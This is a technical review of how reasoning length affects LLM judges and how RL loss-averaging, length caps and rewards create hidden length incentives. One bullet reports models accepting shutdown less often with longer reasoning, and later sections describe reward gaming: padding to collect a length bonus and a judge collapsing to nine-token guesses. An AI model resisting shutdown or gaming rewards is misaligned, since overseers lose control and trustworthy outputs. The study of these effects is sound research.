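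All of these rewrites are limited because the model reads reasoning it would not have produced, whereas a judge in practice writes its own. The same-plan pairs avoid this problem, and they also show little or no benefit from length for most reasoning models.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason. The researchers varied reasoning length in three ways. In the controlled set-up, they asked the model for a particular amount of reasoning, from none to thousands of tokens. In the natural set-up, they had the model answer each question five times and ranked the answers by length, as Su and colleagues did. In the cautioned set-up, they gave the model a budget but said it didn't have to use it all.

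The tasks exposed several kinds of failure:

- **Counting with distractors.** A prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability statements or computer code, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning but fell to 85–90% with long reasoning when the distractors were mathematical. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 70% to 30% in the natural set-up with five distractors.
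- **Familiar framings.** Some trivial questions resembled famous paradoxes. OpenAI's o3 resisted ordinary distractors, but when it recognized a paradox it tended to apply the complicated solution to a question whose answer was simply 1.
- **Predicting grades.** The model estimated students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best guide, but with longer reasoning Claude Opus 4 gave more weight to sleep and stress. Adding examples of students with known grades largely corrected this.
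- **Logic puzzles.** In the natural set-up, the longest traces tried every configuration and second-guessed sound deductions, and accuracy fell. The controlled results were mixed. Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered as its reasoning grew.
- **Questions about being shut down.** The share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning. For o3 it rose from 72% to 76%.

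The controlled counting results are good evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, because the researchers set the reasoning budget and the underlying question stayed equally easy. The results don't establish how often this happens in ordinary use. Gema and colleagues designed most of these tasks to trigger failures, and found no such decline on four standard arithmetic benchmarks, one of which also contains irrelevant information. The models date from 2025, so current ones may handle the same distractors better.

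Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, forced budgets on two open models with 32 billion parameters. When a model tried to stop early, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going, and when it reached the budget they made it answer. The main test used 60 problems from the AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. These are the results for the better model, a DeepSeek-R1 distillation:

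| Budget in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

The diminishing returns are clear, but the decline after 12,000 tokens is uncertain because it is only 0.9 points, or about half a problem out of 60. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that accuracy on a 30-problem AIME set varied by 5 to 15 points between random seeds, and they recommend averaging at least ten runs. Zhou and colleagues used temperature 0, a setting meant to produce the same output every time, so they had no repeated runs to average.

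They also counted how often an answer changed from right to wrong or back as the budget grew, and they report 79 losses and 24 gains from 12,000 tokens onward. That would be a net loss of 55 correct answers out of 60, which is inconsistent with a fall of half a problem, so the counts are not usable as evidence. Accuracy fell somewhat more on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five questions.

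Adding "Wait" may itself cause part of any decline in accuracy, since the word suggests that something is wrong. To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues looked at outputs that were long without being forced and found that they were less accurate too. But 78% of those outputs came from hard problems, so difficulty, rather than length, may explain their lower accuracy.

### How both results can be right

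Same-plan pairs exclude many of the traces in which overthinking happens. In one case from Zhou and colleagues, the model had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens. By 8,000, it had rechecked the boundary cases for possible overcounting and changed the answer to 198. Another trace reached a correct answer, then switched methods and made an arithmetic error. Wang and Reid would not have paired a trace that switched methods with one that stopped at the first answer, because the two have different plans.

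Wang and Reid tested the effect of using more words for the same reasoning and showed that it does little to improve most reasoning models' accuracy. Gema and colleagues instead tested additional reasoning and showed that it can introduce a bad idea. It can also introduce a good one, such as a check that catches an error, which is why accuracy on the AIME test nearly doubled between 500 and 8,000 tokens.

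In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls. They attribute much overthinking to a failure to stop. A model may have an internal signal that its answer is correct and still not use it to end the trace. On this account, the best length is the point where the model has finished the useful work, which will differ between items.

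Longer reasoning can also make the answer a model gives most often more likely to be correct, while making any single answer less reliable. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained several versions of three models, varying how strongly training favored short outputs. In many cases, accuracy peaked at an intermediate length. The best length-penalized version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. For Qwen3-1.7B, though, the version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the best penalized one.

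They then looked at the answer each model gave most often to a problem. That answer kept getting more accurate as reasoning got longer, even where the average single answer got worse. Suppose a short-reasoning model's most common answer is right on 60 of 100 problems, and it gives that answer 90% of the time. A single answer is then right about 54% of the time. If a longer-reasoning version's most common answer is right on 66 problems but it gives that answer only 75% of the time, a single answer is right about 50% of the time. The longer version would therefore be more accurate under majority voting, even though its single answers are less accurate.

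This matters for a judge because most set-ups use one verdict per item. Voting did little to improve Whitehouse and colleagues' pairwise judges, so verdicts that varied between samples were probably a small problem with traces of about 500 tokens. They could be a bigger problem for a judge that writes 10,000 tokens.

### What carries over to judging

The problem with difficulty applies equally to judges because it is arithmetic. The best length for a mathematics model does not carry over to judges, because a judge usually chooses between two options instead of producing an answer from scratch, and it reads at least one attempt at the task before it starts to reason.

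That attempt can mislead it, much as the distractors did in the counting task. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small judges with budgets of 10 and 8,192 tokens. When Qwen2.5-3B judged solutions to GSM-Plus, a set of grade-school math problems, its accuracy fell from 96.0% with the smaller budget to 85.5% with the larger one. The extra errors were concentrated on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer. With more room to reason, the judge followed the student's plausible steps and accepted the conclusion.

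Longer reasoning instead raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, where the task is to work out what a pronoun refers to. Since the test compares two extreme budgets on different models and tasks, it can't identify the best length in between. It does show that reasoning can make a judge less accurate even in mathematics, where the on-off comparisons in the previous section mostly found gains.

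Judges also make decisions about people, and their wrong verdicts can follow stereotypes. *BIASTRACE* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models for this on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people from different social groups. Some questions lack the information needed to choose between two people, so the right answer is "unknown". The researchers counted an answer as biased if it was wrong and matched the stereotype, which happened 0.72% of the time.

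Another model labelled each trace for behaviors such as making assumptions about a group. Of these behaviors, overthinking was the strongest predictor of a biased answer. A trace counted as overthinking if it showed excessive doubt or returned to the same options more than three times. These traces averaged 885 tokens, against 378 for the rest, so length might have been the real predictor.

Ramineni and colleagues added the logarithm of length to their regression. Overthinking still multiplied the odds of a biased answer by 2.47, which would raise a rate of 0.7% to about 1.7%. Length also predicted biased answers, with an odds ratio of 4.09 for each unit of log length. The two ratios use different scales, so the larger one doesn't mean that length matters more.

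The regression controls for the type of question, the social category, the prompt and the model, but not for each individual question. A confusing question could cause both the repeated doubt and the biased answer. Reducing overthinking might therefore reduce bias less than these ratios suggest.

A prompt that warned the model about bias reduced biased answers overall, but overthinking predicted them more strongly under that prompt. This is relevant to judges, whose prompts often contain similar warnings. GPT-OSS-120B showed no overthinking. It gave fewer biased answers at medium effort, where its traces averaged 86 tokens, than at low effort, where they averaged 24. A little reasoning can evidently help compared with almost none, even on a task where long, circular reasoning is associated with bias.

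### Running the paired test on a judge

Wang and Reid's method needs only a few changes to work on a judge:

1. Collect at least 400 labelled items of the kind the judge will see. Run the judge ten or more times on each at its normal temperature, with a token limit high enough for every trace to finish. A pairwise judge should see the two responses in the same order each time, with half of the items in each order.
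2. For each item, pair a shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long, without looking at the verdicts. If few items offer such a pair, the judge's length varies too little for this test.
3. Mask the scores and verdicts, and ask a different model whether the two traces apply the same criteria and check the same claims. Review a sample of its decisions by hand, since the choice of model changed one of Wang and Reid's results.
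4. Count the pairs in which only one trace led to the right verdict, and calculate the difference in accuracy:

$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

Here b is the number of pairs where only the longer trace was right, c is the number where only the shorter one was right, and n is the total number of matched pairs, including those where both traces were right or both were wrong.

Suppose each of 400 items supplies one matched pair of traces. Only the longer trace is correct in 22 pairs, and only the shorter one in 18. The difference is 4/400, or one percentage point in favor of length, with a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +4, so the result is compatible with no effect. If only one trace is correct in 10% of pairs, as here, narrowing the interval to one point either way takes about 3,800 items. Pairs from the same item are not independent, so when an item supplies several, they should be averaged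 before the items are combined.

It is worth calculating the same difference for all the pairs from step 2, including those with different plans. The two results together suggest what to do next:

| All pairs | Same-plan pairs | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer is worse | No difference | The judge gets lost, or writes more after a mistake | Treat unusually long traces as a warning, and test a lower budget before imposing one |
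| Longer is better | No difference | Longer traces contain useful checks | Ask for those checks in the prompt |
| No difference | No difference | Extra length adds cost without accuracy | Try a shorter setting |
| Longer is better | Longer is better | Fuller wording helps, or the plan matching missed some checks | Read what the longer traces add |

Only an intervention can settle the first row, because a long trace may be the result of a mistake. One option is the comparison of two effort settings described earlier. Another is to take finished traces, remove every statement of the verdict, and make three versions of each: the original, a compressed one, and the compressed one padded back to its original length with neutral text. The judge then gives a verdict from each version. If the compressed version does as well as the original, the judge did not need the extra words. If the original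 beats both of the others, the compression removed something useful that length alone can't replace.

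## Finding hidden length incentives in the training set-up

A judge's reasoning traces can change length during training even when no reward is based on length. JudgeLRM's traces grew without a length reward, while those of Whitehouse and colleagues' pairwise judges settled at about 500 tokens. An implicit length incentive is pressure on trace length from something other than a length reward, such as the way the trainer averages the loss, the maximum output length, the training items or the prompt. A developer who overlooks it may take longer traces as a sign that the judge is learning to reason better.

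### Dividing each output by its own length

Although every token in an output shares the same advantage, GRPO averages over the tokens within each output before averaging across the group. At the first update after sampling, each token in output i therefore has this weight:

$$w_i = \frac{A_i}{G\,T_i}$$

Here A is the output's advantage, T is its length in tokens and G is the number of outputs in the group. G is the same for every output, so the differences come from A/T.

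If a wrong judgment has an advantage of −1, each token gets a penalty of 0.005 when the judgment is 200 tokens long, but only 0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long. The same arithmetic favors short judgments when they are right. With an advantage of +1, each token gets 0.005 in the short judgment and 0.001 in the long one.

To see which effect is larger, suppose a judge decides at its 200th token whether to give a verdict or continue to 1,000 tokens, and does each half the time. Out of eight judgments, four are short and four are long. Length doesn't affect accuracy, and three of the four judgments at each length are wrong.

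With advantages fixed at +1 and −1, those of the short judgments add up to −2, which gives −2/200 = −0.010 on the decision to stop. Those of the long judgments also add up to −2, which gives −2/1,000 = −0.002 on the decision to continue. Stopping gets the larger penalty, so the judge learns to continue more often. If three of four were right instead, the signs would flip and the judge would learn to stop. So the effect depends on how often the judge is wrong. *Fast-Slow Thinking for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (Xiao, Gan and colleagues, 2025) and *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) both draw this conclusion about GRPO.

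But GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1 only when half the group is right. With two right judgments out of eight, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. One right and three wrong judgments at the same length then add up to zero, so the update favors neither stopping nor continuing. The advantages cancel like this at any accuracy, as long as length and correctness are unrelated. Liu, Yin and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they describe the bias in GRPO as not very significant, because right and wrong outputs roughly balance in each step.

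The division matters when right and wrong judgments differ in length. Suppose a group has two right judgments, of 100 and 1,100 tokens, and two wrong ones of 500 tokens each. The right ones are longer on average, but the division gives the 100-token judgment by far the largest weight per token. If the judge is equally likely to stop after every token, it learns to write less with the division and more without it.

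Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, attribute growing outputs to this division combined with equal credit for every token. Equal credit explains why padding can survive, but it doesn't favor padding on its own, because padding in a wrong judgment gets the same penalty as the other tokens in that judgment. Padding should spread only if padded judgments are right more often than others in their group, or if something upsets the balance between credit for right judgments and penalties for wrong ones.

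### Other ways to average

DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, averages over all tokens in the group at once. Dr. GRPO removes the division by length and stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) averages separately over all tokens of the right outputs and all tokens of the wrong ones, then weights the two averages by the number of outputs in each set.

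Suppose a group contains two right judgments, of 200 and 400 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 400 and 1,000. The advantages are +1 and −1. These are the weights on each token, in thousandths:

| Averaging rule | Right, 200 | Right, 400 | Wrong, 400 | Wrong, 1,000 | Share of total weight, right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within each output first (GRPO) | 1.25 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −0.25 | 50 : 50 |
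| Over all tokens (DAPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 30 : 70 |
| Balanced | 0.83 | 0.83 | −0.36 | −0.36 | 50 : 50 |

Dr. GRPO's weights have the same proportions as DAPO's within a group, but not between groups. Dr. GRPO does not divide by length at all, so a group of long judgments changes the judge more than a group of short ones.

Averaging over all tokens removes the advantage that short correct judgments have under GRPO, but it gives more total weight to whichever group is longer, the correct judgments or the wrong ones. In the table, the wrong judgments get 70% of the weight. Balanced aggregation restores the even split between the two groups and still weights all tokens within a group equally.

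Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, says the opposite, that averaging over all tokens favors length and averaging within each output first removes the bias. A long output does have more total influence when every token counts equally. But Verma also says that averaging over all tokens spreads a long wrong answer's penalty thinly, and the table shows this happening under GRPO's rule instead. Under GRPO, each token of the 1,000-token wrong judgment gets −0.25 and each token of the 400-token one gets −0.63, while DAPO gives −0.50 to the tokens of both.

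Leaving out the division by output length is the neutral rule, because it follows the gradient of expected reward, which training aims to raise. That gradient gives each token its output's full advantage, however long the output is. Dividing by each output's own length departs from the gradient. A developer who takes Verma's advice to stop traces from growing would be adding this division.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) also divides by output length, but less visibly. Trainers compare an output's probability before and after an update, and clip the ratio to prevent large steps. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole output and takes its T-th root, where T is the output's length. Liu, Yin and colleagues show that this root gives the gradient the same factor of 1/T as in GRPO.

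GSPO also clips entire outputs instead of single tokens. With a common setting that allows larger increases than decreases in an output's probability, it discards more wrong outputs than right ones, which upsets the balance between the two that protects GRPO. Most of the remaining outputs are right, and among those, dividing by length favors the short ones.

### How much the averaging rule matters

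Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with GRPO and GSPO, keeping everything but the loss the same. GRPO lengthened its outputs and GSPO shortened them. They then multiplied each output's loss by its length, which cancels GSPO's division. On two text models, this version wrote much longer outputs and scored higher on AIME 2024:

| Model | Tokens, GSPO | Tokens, corrected | Accuracy, GSPO | Accuracy, corrected |
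|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7% | 83.6% |

The averaging rule can change length a great deal. But the higher accuracy doesn't show that the extra tokens helped, because the correction also changes how much the model learns from each output.

Huang and colleagues found smaller differences between the other rules. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems and averaged accuracy over six benchmarks. These are the results at the end of training, in percent:

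| Model and training set | Within each output first | Over all tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

Balanced aggregation came first in three of the four settings. At each run's best point during training, it came first in only two, and all three rules were within 1.4 points of each other. The main benefit of balanced aggregation seems to be that accuracy falls less late in training.

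Huang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to their output lengths. Averaging over all tokens suits a model whose outputs vary widely in length, while averaging within each output suits one whose wrong outputs are much longer than its right ones. Before choosing an averaging method, a developer can measure how much a judge's outputs vary in length and how much longer its wrong outputs are than its right ones.

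Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, tested a case where the division should matter more. They trained some models only on right outputs, where the division should favor short answers, and others only on wrong outputs, where it should favor long ones, so the two effects could not offset each other.

They didn't compare output lengths, but they also tested the models with a limit of 8,192 tokens, which should lower scores more for models that write more. Under that limit, their 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 3.8 points on AIME 2024 after training on right outputs and 5.3 after training on wrong ones. With the length bias removed from training, the losses were 3.7 and 4.9. The gap shrank only from 1.5 points to 1.2, so the division probably explains only a small part of it. Removing the bias also changed the models' scores without the limit by less than two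 points.

All these models solve problems rather than judge answers, so the evidence is enough to justify checking the averaging rule when a judge's traces change length, but not enough to assume that the rule is the cause.

Trainers can use different averaging rules under the same algorithm name. Huang and colleagues note that verl, a popular training library, averages over all tokens by default. Whitehouse and colleagues used GRPO in verl, so they may have trained their judges without the division by response length that is part of GRPO's published definition.

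### Pressure from the training items

Xiao and colleagues sorted geometry problems by how many of eight attempts a model got right. Training only on the hard problems made the model's outputs much longer with little gain in accuracy, while training only on the easy ones made them shorter and still improved accuracy.

They attribute this to the division by length, since a model is wrong more often on hard problems. A simpler explanation that fits equally well is that hard problems may need more steps, so the longer attempts in a group are more likely to be right and earn the reward. Rerunning the experiment without the division would distinguish between the two explanations.

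Liu, Yin and colleagues also found that whether outputs grew or shrank varied with the training data. With the same averaging rule in both runs, GSPO shortened outputs when the team trained on ViRL39k, a mixed set of questions about images, but lengthened them when the team added harder mathematics problems.

The mix of easy and hard pairs can therefore determine how long a judge's traces are. If the reward depends only on the verdict, the pressure on length comes from pairs the judge gets right only some of the time, and the set of such pairs changes as the judge improves.

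### Length caps

Every training run has a maximum output length. A judgment that reaches it usually has no verdict, and the reward function counts it as wrong. Nohara and colleagues set the maximum at 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of outputs would exceed it at the start of training.

Even a 10% truncation rate can create strong pressure to write less. If 10% of judgments are truncated at the length cap and the judge is right in 75% of the rest, whatever their length, the finished judgments have an average advantage of about +0.16, while each truncated one gets −1.44. The judge learns to write less even though shorter judgments are no more accurate than longer ones that finish. Leaving truncated judgments out of the update removes this pressure.

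Training under a token cap can strongly affect how many tokens a model needs, as results from Mu and colleagues show. Before training, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 16 points lower on AIME 2024 with an 8,192-token limit at test time than without one. After training with a cap of 8,192 tokens, the same limit lowered its score by only 2.8 points. Its score without a limit fell by about one point, so the training mainly taught it to finish within the cap.

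Some trainers raise the cap in stages. In one experiment, Mu and colleagues raised it from 8,192 tokens to 16,384 and then 24,576, following earlier work that found over-length outputs to be mostly wrong or endlessly repetitive. If traces get longer right after such a change, the obvious explanation is that the lower cap had been limiting them.

A configuration can also contain an explicit length penalty that nobody on the project chose. DAPO's standard set-up reduces the reward as an output nears the length cap. Nohara and colleagues switched this penalty off so that it would not interfere with their experiments. Liu, Yin and colleagues kept a similar one, which subtracts up to 0.3 points over the last 512 or 4,096 tokens before the cap.

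### Formats, prompts and imitated traces

A format reward gives points for things like putting the reasoning between tags. If every judgment in a group has the right format, this reward is the same for all of them and cancels out. But when the verdicts are equally good, a difference in formatting can matter a lot. Suppose a right verdict earns 3 points and correct formatting adds 1. If four judgments are all right but one loses the formatting point because it lacks a closing tag, the rewards are 4, 4, 4 and 3. The badly formatted judgment gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong verdict gets in a group with three right ones.

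If long judgments lack a closing tag more often, perhaps because they hit the length cap, the format reward penalizes length. An empty trace between two tags can still earn the full reward. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a format reward to their 8-billion-parameter judge, RewardBench accuracy hardly changed and JudgeBench accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

Prompts affect length by determining what the judge writes at the start of training. A pointwise prompt leads to shorter traces because the judge has no second response to compare. Whitehouse and colleagues replaced their simple pairwise prompt with one that included instructions to plan the evaluation and then carry it out. The change had no consistent benefit, as accuracy rose by 2.3 points on JudgeBench and fell by 1.6 on RM-Bench. The simpler prompt tended to produce richer traces, with criteria, reference answers and second checks.

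Imitating a stronger model's traces can have a much larger effect. Xiao and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with R1-OneVision, a version that learned from long distilled traces before reinforcement learning:

| Geometry problems | Tokens, original | Tokens, R1-OneVision | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, R1-OneVision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 318 | 623 | 72.7% | 69.5% |
| Medium | 406 | 661 | 33.9% | 40.4% |
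| Hard | 412 | 835 | 5.5% | 10.2% |

R1-OneVision produced up to twice as much text on every kind of problem but was more accurate only on the harder ones. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues report that output length changed by between −20% and +10% in similar models trained only with reinforcement learning. When a judge is first trained on distilled traces, the length of its output probably reflects the teacher model's style more than what the judge learned about judging.

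### Discounting in PPO

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is an older method that trains a second model, the critic, to estimate future reward. PPO can also discount later rewards. With a discount of 0.999 per token, a reward of 1 at the end of a judgment is worth 0.82 at the first token if the judgment is 200 tokens long, and 0.37 if it is 1,000 tokens long.

Discounting makes a right judgment earn more if it is short. If a wrong verdict earns −1, discounting also shrinks the penalty for a long judgment to −0.37, which gives the judge a reason to write more when it is likely to be wrong. If a wrong verdict earns 0, only the incentive for short judgments remains. Setting the discount factor to 1 removes both effects.

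A second setting, usually called λ, controls how much of each token's training signal comes from the final reward and how much from the critic's estimates. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a direct weight of only 0.6% on a token 100 places before the end, so almost all of that token's signal comes from the critic. If the critic's estimates are too high or too low for long traces, that error can become a length incentive.

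### The judge that settled on nine tokens

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained Qwen3-8B as a judge of research ideas. Given a research goal and descriptions of two methods, the judge predicts which method scored better on a benchmark. The labels come from published leaderboards.

A right verdict earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 3. The reasoning tags and the answer marker each added half a point if present and subtracted half if missing. Nothing rewarded length, which was capped at 3,600 tokens.

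One version began reinforcement learning with DAPO without first imitating any traces. Towards 24,000 training steps, its outputs grew sharply and its reward collapsed. Its outputs then shrank to 9 tokens and stayed there, which left room for the tags and the verdict but not for any reasoning. The reward recovered to about its earlier level.

The cap on output length may explain the switch. A judgment cut off before its verdict scores about −3, because it can't be counted as correct. A judge that guesses immediately in the correct format scores +4 if right and −2 if wrong, an average of +1. Once long outputs started getting cut off, even guessing would have scored higher, and this judge had already learned to be more accurate than that.

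By the end of training, the reasoning was not improving the judge's training reward. It may still have helped earlier, since the judge could have learned something while writing traces and later applied it without them. Training reward is also a poor guide to how the judge performs on new pairs.

The test results suggest that the task needs little written reasoning. Mule and colleagues, like JudgeBench, count a judge as correct only if it gives the right verdict with the two responses shown in either order, so random guessing scores 25%. A supervised model that outputs only the label scored 77.1%. A judge trained first to imitate example reasoning traces and then with DAPO wrote coherent reasoning but scored 71.4%.

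On 705 pairs from other fields, the order reversed, with the reasoning judge scoring 48.4% and the label-only model 45.7%. Reinforcement learning may have helped these judges generalize, but probably not through careful reasoning in the trace. Another version, trained with Dr. GRPO, scored 49.1%, although its traces had shrunk to superficial remarks, such as preferring an idea for being "more recent" when neither description contained a date. That version also did best on a separate set of 1,750 pairs, with 67.5%, against 63.4% for the label-only model and 61.8% for the judge with coherent traces.

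The shrinking traces also suggest a limit of Dr. GRPO. Removing the division makes the averaging rule neutral to length, but a judge can still learn to write less if short judgments get as much reward as long ones.

Mule and colleagues first tried to prevent the collapse by penalizing outputs under 600 characters and keeping the judge closer to its original behavior. The judge then repeated three or four sentences before giving its label. Training it to imitate example traces before DAPO training worked better. Explanations taken from papers for 170 pairs were enough to keep its reasoning coherent throughout DAPO.

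### Auditing a training configuration

Most of these incentives are visible in the configuration or the training logs:

| Setting | What to check | Likely effect on length |
|---|---|---|
| Loss averaging | Whether the code divides each output's loss by its own length | Extra weight on short outputs, right or wrong |
| Clipping and filtering | The share of right and wrong outputs that each removes | Shorter traces if mostly right outputs remain and the division is on |
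| Length cap | How many judgments reach it, and whether they count as wrong | Shorter traces if they do |
| Overlong penalty | Default values copied from another project | Shorter traces near the cap |
| Format reward | Whether an empty trace earns it, and whether long traces fail it more often | Shorter traces in either case |
| Training items | How difficult the pairs with mixed verdicts are | Often longer on hard items and shorter on easy ones |
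| Prompt | Requests for detail, plans or comparisons | A longer starting point |
| Starting model | The length of any traces it learned to imitate | A similar length after training |
| PPO discount | Any value below 1 | Shorter right judgments, and longer wrong ones if errors earn a negative reward |

During training, four checks help to tell useful growth from a side effect:

1. Compare the lengths of right and wrong judgments within the same group. If they are about equal and the traces still grow or shrink, the verdict reward is probably not the cause.
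2. Plot the share of truncated judgments next to the average length. A jump in truncation followed by a sudden fall in length is what the cap would produce.
3. Plot the verdict reward separately from the format reward. A rising total can otherwise hide verdicts that have stopped improving.
4. Every few hundred steps, have the judge evaluate held-out pairs twice, once normally and once with an empty trace. If accuracy is the same, the judge no longer needs its trace for those pairs.

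Restarting training from a checkpoint just before the length changed, and altering only the suspected setting, can confirm whether that setting was the cause. Running each version with two or three random seeds will show whether the difference is larger than the normal variation between runs.

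## Rewarding longer reasoning directly, and the padding that follows

A developer whose judge stops reasoning, like the one that settled at nine tokens, may reward longer traces. Reasoning has also shrunk in other classification models. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), a model rewarded only for correct labels shortened its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) describes a similar collapse after about 70 training steps on a verification task.

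A length reward is the most direct remedy, but it also rewards padding, which is text that adds length without content. Padding is usually easier to learn than better reasoning.

### The JudgeLRM experiment

Chen and colleagues tested a length reward on JudgeLRM-7B, although its traces were already growing without one. They trained the judge for one pass through about 100,000 pairs, with at most 2,048 tokens per judgment. These are the terms of the reward, including the length term that they added in one version:

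| Term | Reward |
|---|---|
| Format | +1.0 if all tags are correct and in order, −0.5 if a score is outside 1 to 10, −1.0 for severe errors |
| Relation | +2.0 for the right winner or a correct tie, −1.5 otherwise |
| Absolute | +1.0 for matching both reference scores, +0.6 for the right relation and scores within two points in total |
| Confidence | +0.2 for the right relation and a gap at least as wide as the reference gap |
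| Length (added) | +0.2 if the trace exceeds 120 tokens, −1.0 if the output reaches the token limit |

A perfect judgment earns 4.2 points without the length bonus and 4.4 with it. The bonus doesn't depend on the verdict, so a wrong judgment also gains 0.2 points if it exceeds 120 tokens.

These are the results on PandaLM's human-labelled pairs:

| Version | Agreement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
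| Supervised training only | 73.57 | 67.31 | 72.23 | 67.98 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.28 | 74.90 | 75.74 | 75.05 |
| Without the absolute and confidence terms | 75.78 | 69.09 | 73.69 | 70.36 |
| With the length reward | 78.28 | 75.81 | 69.19 | 71.34 |

The length reward lowered F1 by 3.7 points but left agreement unchanged, with the judge getting about 782 of the 999 pairs right with or without it. Chen and colleagues describe the effect as a drop of about 3% and conclude that encouraging verbosity does not benefit judging.

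Ties could explain the difference, because they count for a third of the average recall. If the judge with the length reward missed 27 more of the 105 ties and got 27 more of the other pairs right, its agreement would stay the same and its recall would fall by about 6.5 points, as it did.

Ties can make a large difference to these scores. The version without the absolute and confidence terms had an F1 4.7 points below JudgeLRM-7B's on the full test set, but only 1.0 point below on the pairs without ties. Chen and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for the length reward, so that reward may have made the judge worse only at recognizing ties.

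It is also unclear whether the reward made the traces longer, because Chen and colleagues give no trace lengths for that version. The examples they print from other JudgeLRM models are far longer than 120 tokens. One from the 3-billion-parameter judge, after only 500 steps, runs well over 200 words. If nearly every trace passes the threshold, every judgment in a group usually gets the bonus, so it cancels out. The experiment would then have mainly tested the penalty at the token limit.

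Finally, each result comes from a single training run. Two runs with the same reward but different random seeds might also differ by several points of F1, especially if one gives equal scores more often. The ablation therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that this bonus brought no visible benefit on PandaLM. It is only weak evidence that longer traces make a judge worse.

The paper also has some evidence that reasoning helps a judge. Chen and colleagues sorted the PandaLM items into five categories and had a model rate how much reasoning each judgment needed. In office software, where 7% of items needed reasoning, JudgeLRM-7B's F1 was level with the supervised version's. In entertainment and media, where 29% of items did, its F1 was 4.5 points higher. The other three categories fell in between and followed the same trend, although five categories are few for fitting a trend line.

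### When a small bonus outweighs the verdict

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group, so a bonus of 0.2 can matter even though a judgment can get 4.2 points without it. Suppose a judge writes eight perfect judgments for one item, and four are longer than 120 tokens. The long ones receive a reward of 4.4 and the short ones 4.2, with a mean of 4.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The long judgments therefore get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1.

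Now suppose four judgments earn 4.2 and four are wrong and earn −0.5. Without a bonus, the advantages are +1 and −1. If two right and two wrong judgments also earn the length bonus, the advantages become:

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +1.04 | +0.96 |
| Wrong | −0.96 | −1.04 |

The same bonus now changes each advantage by about 0.04. On the item the judge had mastered, it was penalized as much for short reasoning as it is here for being wrong.

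Groups in which every verdict is correct become more common as a judge improves. If each verdict independently had a 70% chance of being correct, 6% of groups of eight would be entirely correct. At 90%, 43% would be. With a 0-or-1 reward plus a length bonus, the judge learns only about length from those groups. JudgeLRM's graded reward terms reduce this problem because correct judgments often earn different amounts.

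A simple remedy is to set a minimum for the divisor. *Chart-RVR* (Sinha, Frunza and colleagues, 2025) divides by the standard deviation only when it is larger than 1. In the group of eight perfect judgments, the advantages would then be +0.1 and −0.1, while those in a group with a mix of right and wrong verdicts would hardly change. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would also give +0.1 and −0.1.

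### Repetition on hard mathematics questions

Much more evidence on length rewards comes from models that solve problems. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) took two models trained to imitate long reasoning traces and rewarded them only for correct answers to mathematics questions. Both models wrote more and more until they reached the length limit, and their training accuracy eventually fell to almost zero.

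To stabilize length, Yeo and colleagues designed the cosine reward. Right answers earn more when they are short, and wrong answers lose less when they are long, so that the model will keep trying on questions it can't yet solve. For an output of L tokens, the reward is:

$$R(L) = r_0 + \frac{r_L - r_0}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

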